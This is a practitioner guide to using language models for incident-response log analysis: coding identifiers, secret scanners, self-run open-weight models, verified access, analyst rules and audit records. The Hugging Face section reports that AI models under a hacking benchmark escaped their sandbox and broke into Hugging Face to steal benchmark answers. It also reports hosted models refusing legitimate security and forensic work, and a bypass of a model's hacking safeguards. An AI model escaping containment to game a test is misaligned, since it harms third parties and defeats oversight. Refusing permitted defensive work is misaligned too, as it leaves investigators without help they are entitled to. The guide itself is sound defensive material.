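When names are replaced with placeholders, a model can still infer that someone logged in as *user-0417* from outside the network, used a service account's password and moved to a second machine. The analyst then restores the names and learns that the intruder went from Keller's laptop to the payroll database.

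An agent needs the same treatment in software, because no analyst sees its search results before they go to the model. A filter that covers only the text an analyst pastes in would miss them, so the program between the log store and the model has to replace identifiers with codes in every result. It must also translate codes back in the model's queries. If the model's query is for all logins by *user-0417*, the program searches for *m.keller* and codes the results before returning them.

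### What substitution breaks

Replacing identifiers carelessly can remove the links between events. The firm knows from its device register that the address 10.0.4.17 in the third raw line belongs to *FIN-LT-07*. If the tool had replaced the host name with *host-012* and the address with an unrelated code, the model could not have connected the payroll login to the laptop. The example table treats the two as one machine, so the coded lines show the connection more clearly than the raw ones. In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an intrusion detector around a language model and preserved such relations between the entities in a log.

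Replacing IP addresses with random substitutes hides the structure of the network. Machines in the same subnet, a section of the network, usually have addresses that begin alike, and an intruder's movement from one subnet to another can be the most important event in the log. A prefix-preserving scheme keeps this information. If two addresses share exactly their first *k* bits, so do their substitutes. But anyone who learns which substitute stands for 10.0.4.17 also learns that every substitute with the same first 24 bits stands for an address beginning with 10.0.4. For a short extract, labels such as *net-A-host-3* are simpler and reveal less.

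Program names should normally stay in the prompt. In preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues, every model spotted a password-stealing tool called *WinBrute.exe*, but a different attack tool went undetected after the attacker renamed it *vUgefal*. Those models are old, and newer ones may judge more by behaviour. Still, a redaction tool that replaces every file name would disguise attack tools just as the attacker's renaming did. The exception is a file name that contains a client's or employee's name.

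The same tests showed that models tend to label unusual but harmless activity as malicious. Replacing names with codes can make this worse by removing the context that explains the activity. A colleague would know that Keller is on call at night, but a model can't infer this from *user-0417*. The analyst can add a short note about the account's normal hours, though each note makes the person easier to recognise.

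Replacing outside addresses with placeholders also removes useful information, since a model cannot recognise *outside-001* as a known control server. The analyst can look up the real address in a local copy of a threat database and add the result to the prompt, if the source's sharing label allows it.

### How many secrets a scanner misses

Secret scanners look for known formats, such as the fixed characters at the start of an AWS key, and for strings that seem too random to be words. Basak, Cox and colleagues tested nine of them in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023). Gitleaks found the most, catching 88% of the secrets in a large collection of public source code, while TruffleHog caught 52%. The researchers traced the misses to faulty patterns, incomplete rules and skipped file types.

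The tools have changed since 2023, and logs differ from source code, but logs may well be harder to clean. Ma and colleagues observe that log formats keep changing as software changes, and that the boundary between fixed text and variable values is often unclear. A rule that matched the password field last month can stop matching after an update without producing an error message.

Finding identifiers seems to be easier. *SDLog* (Aghili et al., 2025) describes a model trained to detect sensitive information in software logs. After learning from only 100 examples from the logs in question, it found 99.5% of the sensitive items. At that rate, if each of the 200 events in the invented case contains four identifiers, the model would miss about four of the 800. Across all 20,000 events, it would miss about 400.

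If a scanner is the only check on the 14 credentials and detects each one with probability *r*, it will miss 14 × (1 − *r*) on average, and the chance that at least one of the five valid ones gets through is 1 − *r*⁵.

| Detection rate | Missed, of 14 | Missed, of the 5 valid | Chance that at least one valid credential gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6.7 | 2.4 | 96% |
| 88% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 47% |
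| 99% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Real misses are likely to cluster. A scanner with no rule for the backup program's keys will miss all of them, so the average doesn't show that the likely outcomes are no misses or several.

A single credential missed by the scanner can do more damage than exposing all 1,200 account names, which open nothing without a password. If that credential is a valid backup key, it opens a copy of the firm's data that includes the 1,200 names and 300 customer addresses. Dragos's attackers sought the keys first and used them to look for more. Once the firm revokes the credential, exposing the names does more damage, because the key no longer works but the names stay the same. The procedure starts with revocation because it protects against the scanner's mistakes, at least for the credentials the firm knows about.

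Encoding is a common reason for a miss. In Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, the password from the example becomes *V2ludGVyLUtpbG4tODM=*. A search for the password will not find that string, but a language model or a thief can easily decode it. Searching for the encoded form requires three variants, because Base64 works on groups of three bytes and the result depends on where in a group the password starts. Windows scripts often use two bytes per character, which doubles the number of variants to six. Decoding the extract locally and then scanning it again is more reliable than searching for every variant.

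Scanners also raise false alarms. Only 46% of what Gitleaks flagged in the comparison was a real secret. In a forensic log, the random-looking strings that a scanner wrongly removes include file hashes and the intruder's encoded commands, which may be what the analyst wants to ask about. Someone has to review the removals to keep that evidence in the prompt.

### Who can still recognise the people in a coded log

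A log in which codes replace names usually remains personal data for the firm that holds the table matching codes to names, and it may remain so for others. The provider knows whose account sent the prompt. If a newspaper reports that the intruder entered through the finance director's laptop, anyone who reads the coded log can work out who *user-0417* is.

If substitutes are consistent, someone who recognises one login can also see every other time that person worked, and from which machine. The firm can limit this by starting a new substitution table for each conversation, so that *user-0417* in one is *user-0083* in the next. The model can then no longer connect the two, and the analyst has to do it locally with both tables. A question about 200 events from a single night fits in one conversation, so it doesn't need this extra step.

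Exact times can also identify someone, because a colleague may remember who was online at 02:14. Shifting every timestamp by the same amount keeps the order and the intervals but hides whether a login happened at night, which is often what made it suspicious. The analyst can keep the original times when the question depends on them and shift them when only the sequence matters.

A firm can also watch for leaks with canary tokens, as Dragos recommends, by placing a fake key that opens nothing in the prompt and treating any attempt to use it as an incident. The key should go in a separate block, never among the log lines, where a model or a later reader could mistake it for evidence. Each conversation needs a different key, and someone has to record which key went into which conversation. If nobody has tried to use a key after a month, that is weak evidence at best that the prompt hasn't leaked,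 since a thief may have read it and cared only about the network map.

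## Running the model on infrastructure the investigator controls

Removing secrets from a prompt takes time, misses some of them, and sometimes removes useful evidence. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can leave the evidence as it is, because no model provider receives it. But it has to find the hardware, secure the software and check that the model is good enough. A company that had planned to use hosted models carried out the best-documented investigation of this kind.

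### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark when the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the benchmark's answers.

Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyse it with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, malicious code and traces of control servers. In a later technical report, quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", so some requests probably got through.

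The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure. Agents using the model went through the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it has not published a comparison with another method.

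Decoding produced the most useful result. The intruder had compressed stolen data, scrambled it with a key using XOR and split it into pieces. XOR combines each byte of data with a byte of the key, and anyone with the key can reverse it. A secret scanner can't distinguish the output from meaningless characters. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the key had leaked into the logs, and that the team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scheme and recover the key.

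According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain scan had found only about 25% of the secrets that decoding found. If the team had relied on the scan to decide which credentials to replace, it would have missed the other three-quarters. Even the decoded set may be incomplete, since the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the team deciphered "most" of the encrypted material.

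The log was also confusing. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains on the site of the training organisation SANS that it was full of the attacking agent's monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team could not tell the benchmark code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A model can easily turn such a log into a convincing timeline of events that never happened, so someone has to check its findings against other records.

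Hugging Face says a second benefit was that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left its environment. This is true of the analysis with GLM-5.2, but the blocked requests had already gone to the hosted models' providers. A filter has to receive a prompt before it can block it, so an investigator whose prompt is blocked has still disclosed the evidence in it, without getting an analysis.

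### Whose computers the model ran on

Hugging Face's phrase "our own infrastructure" could include rented machines. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* says the company used "its own hardware", which is a stronger claim. According to noze, the intruder took credentials from the metadata service of EC2, Amazon's server-rental business, so at least part of Hugging Face's production system ran on rented machines. The published accounts do not establish whether the model also ran there or on servers in the company's own building.

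In either case, no model provider received the evidence. But a client who hears that evidence "never leaves our infrastructure" may assume the response firm owns the machines, and an NDA may treat a cloud company as a separate recipient. A firm that rents its machines should therefore name the company it rents from.

Like stored prompts, the model should be kept out of any system that the intruder may still control.

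### Why hosted models block evidence

The Batch describes how Anthropic filters requests to Claude Opus 5, released in July. A small detector checks the model's internal computations as it processes each request. If the detector finds signs of misuse, a second model reviews the text, and requests that fail this review go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger the filter by reading a log line that the analyst has never seen.

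The text of a request seldom shows who sent it or why. A malicious script is the same whether its author or its victim submits it, and an attacker can claim to be an investigator. Filters also block less suspicious work. Andrew Ng writes in The Batch that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both declined to complete a security review of his team's own open-source program. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a question about configuration options in the version-control program Git.

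After the Hugging Face disclosure, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers. Hugging Face's position is easier to defend, because the incident also shows what models can do with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models that broke in so that it could measure their full hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026).

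Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further in an interview with CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026), saying that the company could not have done the work with an API because of the guardrails. Delangue's business depends on open models, and his claim is too broad because hosting companies also sell API access to open-weight models, often without the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI apply. An investigator who used one of these APIs might avoid the refusals, but would be sending evidence to the kind of company where Dragos found its three break-ins.

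### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic offer to relax their filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. To qualify, an organisation must verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will also need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

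A response firm needs a second approval, because the first covers only work on an organisation's own systems and work for clients counts as external use. The firm can apply for the second only after the first is granted, and the second takes about a week. If Anthropic meets both targets, the firm waits about nine days in total, compared with the four and a half days that the Hugging Face intrusion lasted.

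These definitions also bear on whether client work counts as "internal" under Anthropic's interim zero data retention (ZDR) terms for Fable. The verification programme clearly treats client work as external. The ZDR terms are separate, but a response firm would be unwise to assume that Anthropic defines "internal" differently in them.

Verified access can conflict with short retention. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) could not join the verified access programme in April. The programme now requires data retention by default. Customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos may combine verified access with ZDR, but only for internal use. A response firm that wants fewer refusals while it examines a client's evidence should therefore expect Anthropic to store the prompts.

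The engineering firm in the invented case could apply for access on its own behalf, since its network is internal. It should ask whether the response firm's analysts may use that access, because Anthropic wants outside penetration testers to apply in their own name and may want the same of outside investigators.

The model may still refuse some requests from approved customers, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Lee therefore argues that a firm's fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends trying any hosted model on real malicious artifacts before an incident and keeping a local alternative. A firm can test with old malware that is already public to learn what the filters block without disclosing a client's evidence.

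### Four places to run a model

A public API takes the least work. The provider maintains the model and receives the evidence.

In a cloud tenancy, the investigator rents machines in a cloud company's data centre and controls who can access them. The investigator can install an open-weight model on these machines, and the cloud company has no need to read the prompts. Using Claude or another closed model through a cloud platform is different, even from the same account, because the platform runs the model and the developer's filters usually still apply.

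Confidential computing is meant to stop the owner of a machine from reading the data it processes. The processor encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's program sends the evidence only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved software. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and that software. In an incident at Phala, an attacker could read requests on a server that lacked its full protections, which shows why the check is essential.

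An investigating organisation that has its own hardware can disconnect the model from the internet. No outside company then needs to handle the evidence, but the organisation has to buy, secure and repair the machines.

In the invented case, running the model on the response firm's own machines would also solve several confidentiality problems. The firm already holds the map of 60 hosts, the undecoded script and the other team's notes marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so analysing them there would disclose them to nobody new. It would still have to respect the TLP label and any contract term on how it may use the material.

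### Memory and cost

All of a model's parameters normally have to fit in memory. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token, which saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. TensorFeed gives the total as 744 billion. At 4 bits each, they take up

744 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 372 billion bytes, or 372 GB.

The real figure is higher. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* (2026), which describes the 4-bit version that Hugging Face used, lists 753 billion parameters. According to the description of another build in the same format, *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, that build stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 compressed parameters, which adds half a bit per parameter. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model would take up 753 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 424 GB. This is still an underestimate because some layers stay at 16 bits.

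The model also needs working memory for the intermediate results it keeps for every token in the prompt. Long extracts and several analysts working at once increase the amount. NVIDIA tested its version on B200 and B300 processors, and its example command splits the model across eight processors. Eight B200s with about 180 GB each provide about 1,440 GB, which leaves plenty of room for long prompts.

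Smaller machines may also work. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure says four NVIDIA Spark desktop computers can run GLM-5.2. This is plausible, since four machines with 128 GB of memory each have 512 GB in total. The commenter gives no timings, however, and a large investigation would probably run slowly.

One pass over the logs in the invented case takes 3 million input tokens. The Batch reports that Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the answers total 100,000 tokens, the pass costs 3 × $5 + 0.1 × $25 = $17.50. Repeating searches and resending conversations would raise the cost, but the model would still be one of the cheapest items in the investigation.

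The cost of a self-run model depends on how long the hardware is rented. Suppose a processor rents for $5 an hour and eight together read 2,000 tokens a second. Both figures are assumptions, and a firm should replace them with a supplier's quote and a measured speed. At these rates, the pass takes 25 minutes, and renting the eight processors costs $40 an hour, $6,720 a week, or about $350,000 a year.

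At these rates, a machine in constant use costs about as much per token as the hosted model, and one that sits idle between incidents costs far more. DeGrazia, who teaches forensics with local models, correctly says in *When Frontier Models Say No* that such models can save money on large volumes, but a response firm with a few cases a year shouldn't expect to save any.

The firm can avoid most of the cost of idle hardware by keeping the model files and installation scripts ready and renting processors only when it needs them, but none may be available then. The Batch reports a general shortage of computing power, so the firm may want to reserve some capacity or keep a smaller model on its own machine.

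The table compares the four arrangements. The set-up times and the costs of the self-run options are estimates.

| | Public API | Open-weight model in a cloud tenancy | Open-weight model with confidential computing | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the evidence | The provider, within its terms | The cloud company, if it misused its control of the machines | Nobody outside, if the protections work and the customer checks them | Nobody outside, unless they break in |
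| Capability | The strongest models | The strongest open-weight models | The same, on fewer types of machine | Whatever fits the hardware |
| Cost of one pass over the logs | About $18 | About $40 for one hour | Probably somewhat more than ordinary rented capacity | Mostly the purchase: several hundred thousand dollars for a large server |
| Set-up time | Minutes, or about nine days for verified client work | Hours if rehearsed, otherwise days | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
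| Refusals | Likely for attack material | Only those trained into the model | As in a cloud tenancy | As in a cloud tenancy |

### How well self-run models perform

*ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) compressed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and trained it further on questions and answers drawn from forensic research papers and digital artifacts. The resulting model's parameters need about 4 GB of memory, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The model attributed its answers to the right source 86.6% of the time. It also scored better than both the original model and a version that looked up documents before answering, although forensic professionals found the look-up version's answers more detailed. The study tested knowledge of the field, so these results don't show whether the model can interpret logs correctly.

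Sun and colleagues built SHIELD, a detector that works on logs. A small neural network learns what normal activity looks like by filling in hidden parts of events, then marks the periods in which it fills them in badly. The language model examines only those periods, along with a profile of the machine's normal behaviour. On three collections of logs, SHIELD did better overall than five existing detectors. Preliminary tests suggested that giving a model the raw logs alone would not work. The study did not compare hosted and self-run models, but it suggests that good filtering can make up for some of a smaller model's weakness, because the model has less to read.

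Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and by mid-2026 the best were close behind the best hosted models on general work. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) reports that in June 2026, an Artificial Analysis test of office work placed the open-weight GLM-5.2 between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. About a month later, The Batch reported that Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's broader index and that the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was fourth.

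Compression seems to have little effect on performance. NVIDIA compared its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 with an 8-bit one on five tests, and the scores differed by less than one point on each, which is probably due to chance. On the test closest to reading logs, which involves finding information in long texts, the 4-bit version scored 70.1 and the 8-bit one 69.4.

None of these tests covers forensic work, and the Hugging Face investigators could not compare GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that had blocked much of the same material. Their investigation showed, however, that a self-run model was good enough for investigating a large, real intrusion. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant's model inside the SOC, and analysts reused most of its output. This evidence makes it harder to argue under the GDPR that a hosted model is necessary for routine work.

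A firm should still run its own comparison, using questions whose answers it knows. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models but does not recommend them for everything, and she points out that many workflows can switch between local and commercial models. A firm could give raw evidence only to the local model and send the hosted one a coded extract when a question is too hard.

### Risks that remain

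Investigators who run the model themselves don't send evidence to a model provider, which removes most questions about a provider's retention and transfers. The GDPR's rules on minimisation, notice and monitoring still apply to the investigators' own processing, even if no data leaves their premises. If the firm rents its machines, the cloud company is normally another processor.

Local tools also keep records. Ollama, a popular program for running models, stores prompts typed at its command line in a history file, and LM Studio saves conversations on disk. Web interfaces usually keep chats in a database, and server logs, crash reports and backups may hold more copies. A laptop can therefore contain a client's passwords in readable form long after the case has closed. Before using a tool on evidence, the firm should run a test prompt containing a unique phrase, then search the disk for that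 phrase. It can then switch off the histories it doesn't need, put the rest on an encrypted drive for that client, and set a date for deleting them.

Criminals also publish fake models. In 2026, somebody put a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy filter on Hugging Face. Over about 18 hours, people who loaded it ran a program that stole browser sessions, login tokens and stored passwords. An investigator might download the real filter to remove names from a log.

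Genuine software can carry malicious code too. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CSA Post-Mortem Confirms 172-Package AI Supply Chain Campaign* describes an attack that compromised 172 AI-related software packages, including the French company Mistral's official development kit. The attackers also produced valid certificates of where and how the software was built, so a valid certificate alone does not prove that a package is safe.

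NVIDIA's instructions for GLM-5.2 show where such code could get in. The example installs the latest version of the serving software, so two installations a week apart may differ. The launch command also includes a setting that allows code supplied with the model to run. Hugging Face's intruder had exploited a similar feature, a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset. A safer routine is to:

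1. download the model from its developer's verified account, well before an incident
2. choose file formats that hold only parameters, and read any code that comes with them
3. record the exact version and fingerprint of every file and package
4. test everything on a machine that holds no evidence and no real credentials
5. copy the approved files to the forensic machine, and block its access to the internet

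The serving software, which receives prompts and runs the model, can have security flaws. In 2024, the security company Wiz found one in Ollama that let outsiders take over an exposed server. Ollama also doesn't require a password by default. In 2025, the developers of vLLM, a widely used alternative, fixed a maximum-severity flaw in an optional component. A model server that holds evidence should accept connections only from the investigators' machines, and someone has to install security updates between incidents.

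The last risk is political. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after trying others. Members of the US Congress still object to American companies using such models. The Batch reports that the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 after a White House adviser said Moonshot had built it by copying the abilities of Fable 5. Experts doubted the adviser's claim because Fable had been public for only a few weeks.

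Delangue told CBS that his company had used "the American version of a Chinese model", and that NVIDIA had made the model better. NVIDIA's description only partly supports this, because it says NVIDIA compressed Z.ai's model without further training and measured almost identical scores for the two versions. Any hidden bias or planted behaviour in the original would probably survive compression.

Running the model offline stops it from sending evidence to China or anywhere else, but does not show that its answers are trustworthy. Investigators should check its findings, as they should with an American model. An incident response firm with US government clients should also ask whether those clients' contracts allow Chinese models and, if not, test a model from another country.

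### When a hosted model disappears

Governments can also cut off access to hosted models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. The US government had used export controls to block their distribution after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against use for hacking, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

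An investigation that depended on either model would have lost it for 19 days, more than four times the length of the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither a good contract nor verified access would have helped the customer. Switching to another hosted model means accepting new retention terms, possibly asking the client to approve a new sub-processor, and using prompts that nobody has tested on the new model.

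A provider can also cut off a single customer. Delangue told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident cannot risk having its account flagged, and an account that submits attack code all night could easily be flagged. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded, and GLM-5.2's MIT licence allows commercial use. A government could still forbid the firm from using the model, but the firm would usually have time to prepare a replacement.

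## Setting rules for analysts and keeping records

Setting up a self-run model achieves little if analysts paste data into a hosted chatbot because it is already open. Analysts decide many times a day what to paste and where, so an organisation's rules have to suit the way they already work.

### What analysts do now

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). It covers 45 analysts who volunteered to try GPT-4 at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Three researchers sorted the analysts' 3,090 queries by task, subject and wording, and agreed closely when they coded the same sample separately. The number of analysts using the model each month rose from 4 in May 2023 to 25 by February 2024, and daily queries rose from fewer than 10 to more than 30. One analyst wrote about 600 of the queries. CSIRO, the Australian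 research agency, plans a follow-up with two years of data, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

eSentire had set rules. Analysts reached the model through an internal gateway, under a contract that required deletion after 30 days and ruled out training. They could enter data that the company classed as public or internal, but nothing confidential, which meant anything protected by law or contract. Yet many of the queries concerned commands, and in one published answer the model explains that a command was trying to log in as a particular user without a password. The published version masks the name, so an account name seems to have reached the model. It may have counted as internal, and the researchers did not check whether analysts followed the policy. But commands at a monitoring company often come from clients' machines, and an analyst in the middle of an alert is badly placed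 to judge whether a client's contract covers one line of text.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. Nineteen reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC, although 24 of the 25 distrusted the providers. A security chief said that employees forward data to their private e-mail to put it into ChatGPT. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because people may hide their own unauthorised use. In a survey by Mindgard, which sells security for AI systems, 24% of security practitioners admitted using AI through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions, according to CIO Influence.

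Less evidence supports the more specific claim that SOC analysts paste incident data into AI tools for triage and that their employers' policies never covered it. The news aggregator PulseAugur carried the claim, but its source is a Mastodon post by someone who noticed the practice "during a routine review". This is one person's account, though it is consistent with the interviews.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (2026), by Nath, Huang and colleagues, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 200 posts that described active use, 103 mentioned general-purpose models and only 37 mentioned products made for security. Reddit users are probably keener on new tools than most of their colleagues, and nobody can verify their jobs. Still, Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) also points to informal use.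 It found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### Why analysts get around bans

One senior analyst in the Reddit collection reported that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than 2. For ten such alerts a shift, that would save roughly seven hours. The analyst's figures are unverified, and another poster complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as dealing with incidents. But an analyst who has saved that much time will not easily return to the slower method because of a policy document.

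Blocking AI applications helps less than managers may hope because it leaves other routes open. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports Netskope's finding that nine in ten organisations block at least one AI application and that the average organisation blocks ten. Violations still more than doubled. These figures do not prove blocking useless, since some of the rise may reflect heavier use and it might have been steeper without the blocks.

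Survey evidence suggests that employers may reduce unapproved use of AI tools by providing an approved one. Rowe reports in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* that Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US for the security firm BlackFog in November 2025. Most respondents (63%) thought it acceptable to use AI tools without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option. These were office workers in general, and SOC analysts may be more careful.

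The same survey found that 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved. A rule that approves "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is therefore too loose. It has to name the type of account, because free and business accounts have different terms. Microsoft similarly advises SOCs that the choice of product matters less than whether the organisation has approved it and keeps prompts within its data rules.

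### One page of rules

eSentire's four classes of data suit a company that wants to keep clients' secrets out of a general assistant. They are too coarse for an investigation, where nearly everything is confidential. The table below sorts prompts by content instead. If a prompt fits several rows, the strictest one applies.

| What the prompt contains | Approved model | Before sending | Who decides |
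|---|---|---|---|
| Public information, or a general question without case details | Any hosted model, through the company's account | Nothing further | The analyst |
| A short log extract with names coded and secrets removed | A hosted model the client has authorised, with ZDR if available | Run the gateway's scan; remove web addresses and subject lines | The analyst |
| Raw logs, or lists of staff or customers | Self-run only | Cut the data to what the question needs | The analyst |
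| A network map, an undecoded script or details of an unpatched flaw | Self-run only | Check embargoes and sharing labels | The lead investigator |
| A working credential | Self-run only, and only to find or trace credentials | Revoke it, unless the lead has decided to wait | The lead investigator; nobody may approve a hosted model |
| Health, beliefs, or suspicion of a named employee | None until a lawyer has answered | Explain why the question needs this data | The client's lawyer or data protection officer |
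| Anything the analyst cannot classify | Self-run only | Ask the lead investigator | The lead investigator |

In the invented case, an analyst at the response firm has four questions at 03:00. To find the first account the intruder used, the analyst wants to send 200 coded events to a hosted model. The second row allows this only if the client, the engineering firm, has authorised the provider. It has not, so the analyst rings its named approver and starts work on the self-run model in the meantime.

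The script stays on the self-run model because it exploits an unpatched flaw. The map stays there too, if the analyst needs a model at all to find out whether the intruder could have reached the payroll server. A local search can match the 300 customer addresses, so the third row doesn't apply to them. Administrators revoke the five valid credentials, and analysts keep all 14 out of hosted prompts.

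If the response firm has no self-run model ready, it can handle the restricted rows only with ordinary software and help from colleagues. This is slow, so the firm has good reason to prepare a self-run model in advance.

### Building the rules into a gateway

Analysts will forget a table of rules under pressure, and some will never have seen it. Backslash Security, summarising a 2026 SANS survey on AI, reports that half of leaders believe their organisation has a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagree. Backslash recommends putting governance into approvals and audit trails that staff can point to. In an investigation, the natural place for these is the gateway that all requests pass through.

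The analyst chooses a case and a row of the table, and the gateway offers only the models that row allows. The gateway scans the prompt, including any search results an agent has added, and either replaces the secrets it finds or blocks the prompt. Its alerts should record only the type of each secret and its position in the prompt, because alerts that included the secrets would expose them.

A gateway can't control traffic that bypasses it. Blocking a chatbot's web address also blocks the company's own business account, so some providers let a customer's web proxy add a marker to each request that limits logins to that account. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. The company also needs controls on outgoing e-mail, given what Thurner and colleagues heard about private accounts. These controls don't prevent someone from photographing a screen with a phone, and the best remedy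 for that is still an approved tool that answers quickly.

A response firm should keep each client's data separate inside the gateway too, because a shared search index could put one client's evidence into a prompt about another's. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that each client gets a separate server and that this separation carried over to the language-model tools.

### Permissions for agents and connectors

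An agent should have its own account for each case, with an expiry date and read-only access limited to the machines and dates under investigation. If it uses the analyst's account, it can open everything the analyst can. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a tester who had found a badly configured Copilot that gave access to salary data for all employees.

Connectors need similar limits. Hilgert and colleagues describe a setting in the Model Context Protocol, called roots, that specifies which files and directories a server may access. The operating system should enforce the same boundary in case the server has a fault. Hilgert and colleagues also note that a server can change its tools while it is running, so a security review may not cover the tools an agent calls later. The host application should therefore refuse any tool whose name and description differ from the approved list.

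### Approvers and rehearsals

SANS Institute warns that an attacker can go from first access to full administrator control of a network in eight minutes. No approval process will keep up with that, and containment should not depend on one, because an administrator can lock an account without using a model.

The response firm and the client should each name an approver and a deputy for every night of the year. The client's approver can authorise a provider, and the firm's lead can decide how to classify difficult evidence. Both people need a phone number that works when the client's e-mail is down. If nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes, the evidence stays on the self-run model. Each approval should name the case, the provider and the kind of data, and should expire when the incident ends so that a decision made at 03:00 does not become permanent policy.

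A rehearsal should use real malicious samples, as a test of a hosted model's filters would. The team can keep them on an isolated machine and mix them into made-up logs with a fake password and a fake sick note. The exercise should answer practical questions:

- Does the gateway catch the password when it appears in a search result?
- Does the analyst notice the sick note?
- How long does the client's approver take to answer an unannounced call at night?
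- If the hosted model refuses, how soon does the self-run one produce a useful answer?
- Can a colleague who was absent reconstruct the analysis from the record?

### What makes an analysis checkable

Hilgert and colleagues argue that an investigator should be able to reconstruct every step from the input data, model version, prompts and outputs. A forensic record also needs to link the extract to the original evidence and show that a person checked the answer. This link is usually a hash of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. These entries, again invented, would cover the question about the first account.

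| Record | Example | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | Hash of the file of 20,000 events, taken at collection | Whether the file has changed since |
| Origin of the extract | Search terms, software version, coding table, and hash of the 200 coded events | Whether the extract came from that file |
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings and retention terms | What the technology could do at the time |
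| Prompt and output | Full text, with standing instructions and tool results | Whether the question was leading, and what the model left out |
| Approval | Name of the client's approver, time and scope | Who allowed the disclosure |
| Human verification | "Compared with raw events 4118 and 4131. Account correct; time zone wrong, corrected." | Whether the finding rests on the evidence |

The exact model version matters because cases can continue after a model has been replaced. In The Hacker News' *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), a SANS author recalls testifying two years after an investigation, when better tools existed than those available when the team collected the logs. An opposing lawyer can exploit that gap. According to the article, the tool's name is enough when AI is built into a forensic product, since the other side's experts can research it, but records of a general-purpose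 model should include the exact version.

Even a complete record does not let another examiner repeat the analysis exactly, because the same prompt can produce a different answer and the provider may have retired the model. The examiner can still repeat the comparison between the finding and the raw events, so the verification entry should cite particular lines instead of just having a box marked "reviewed", which would prove very little.

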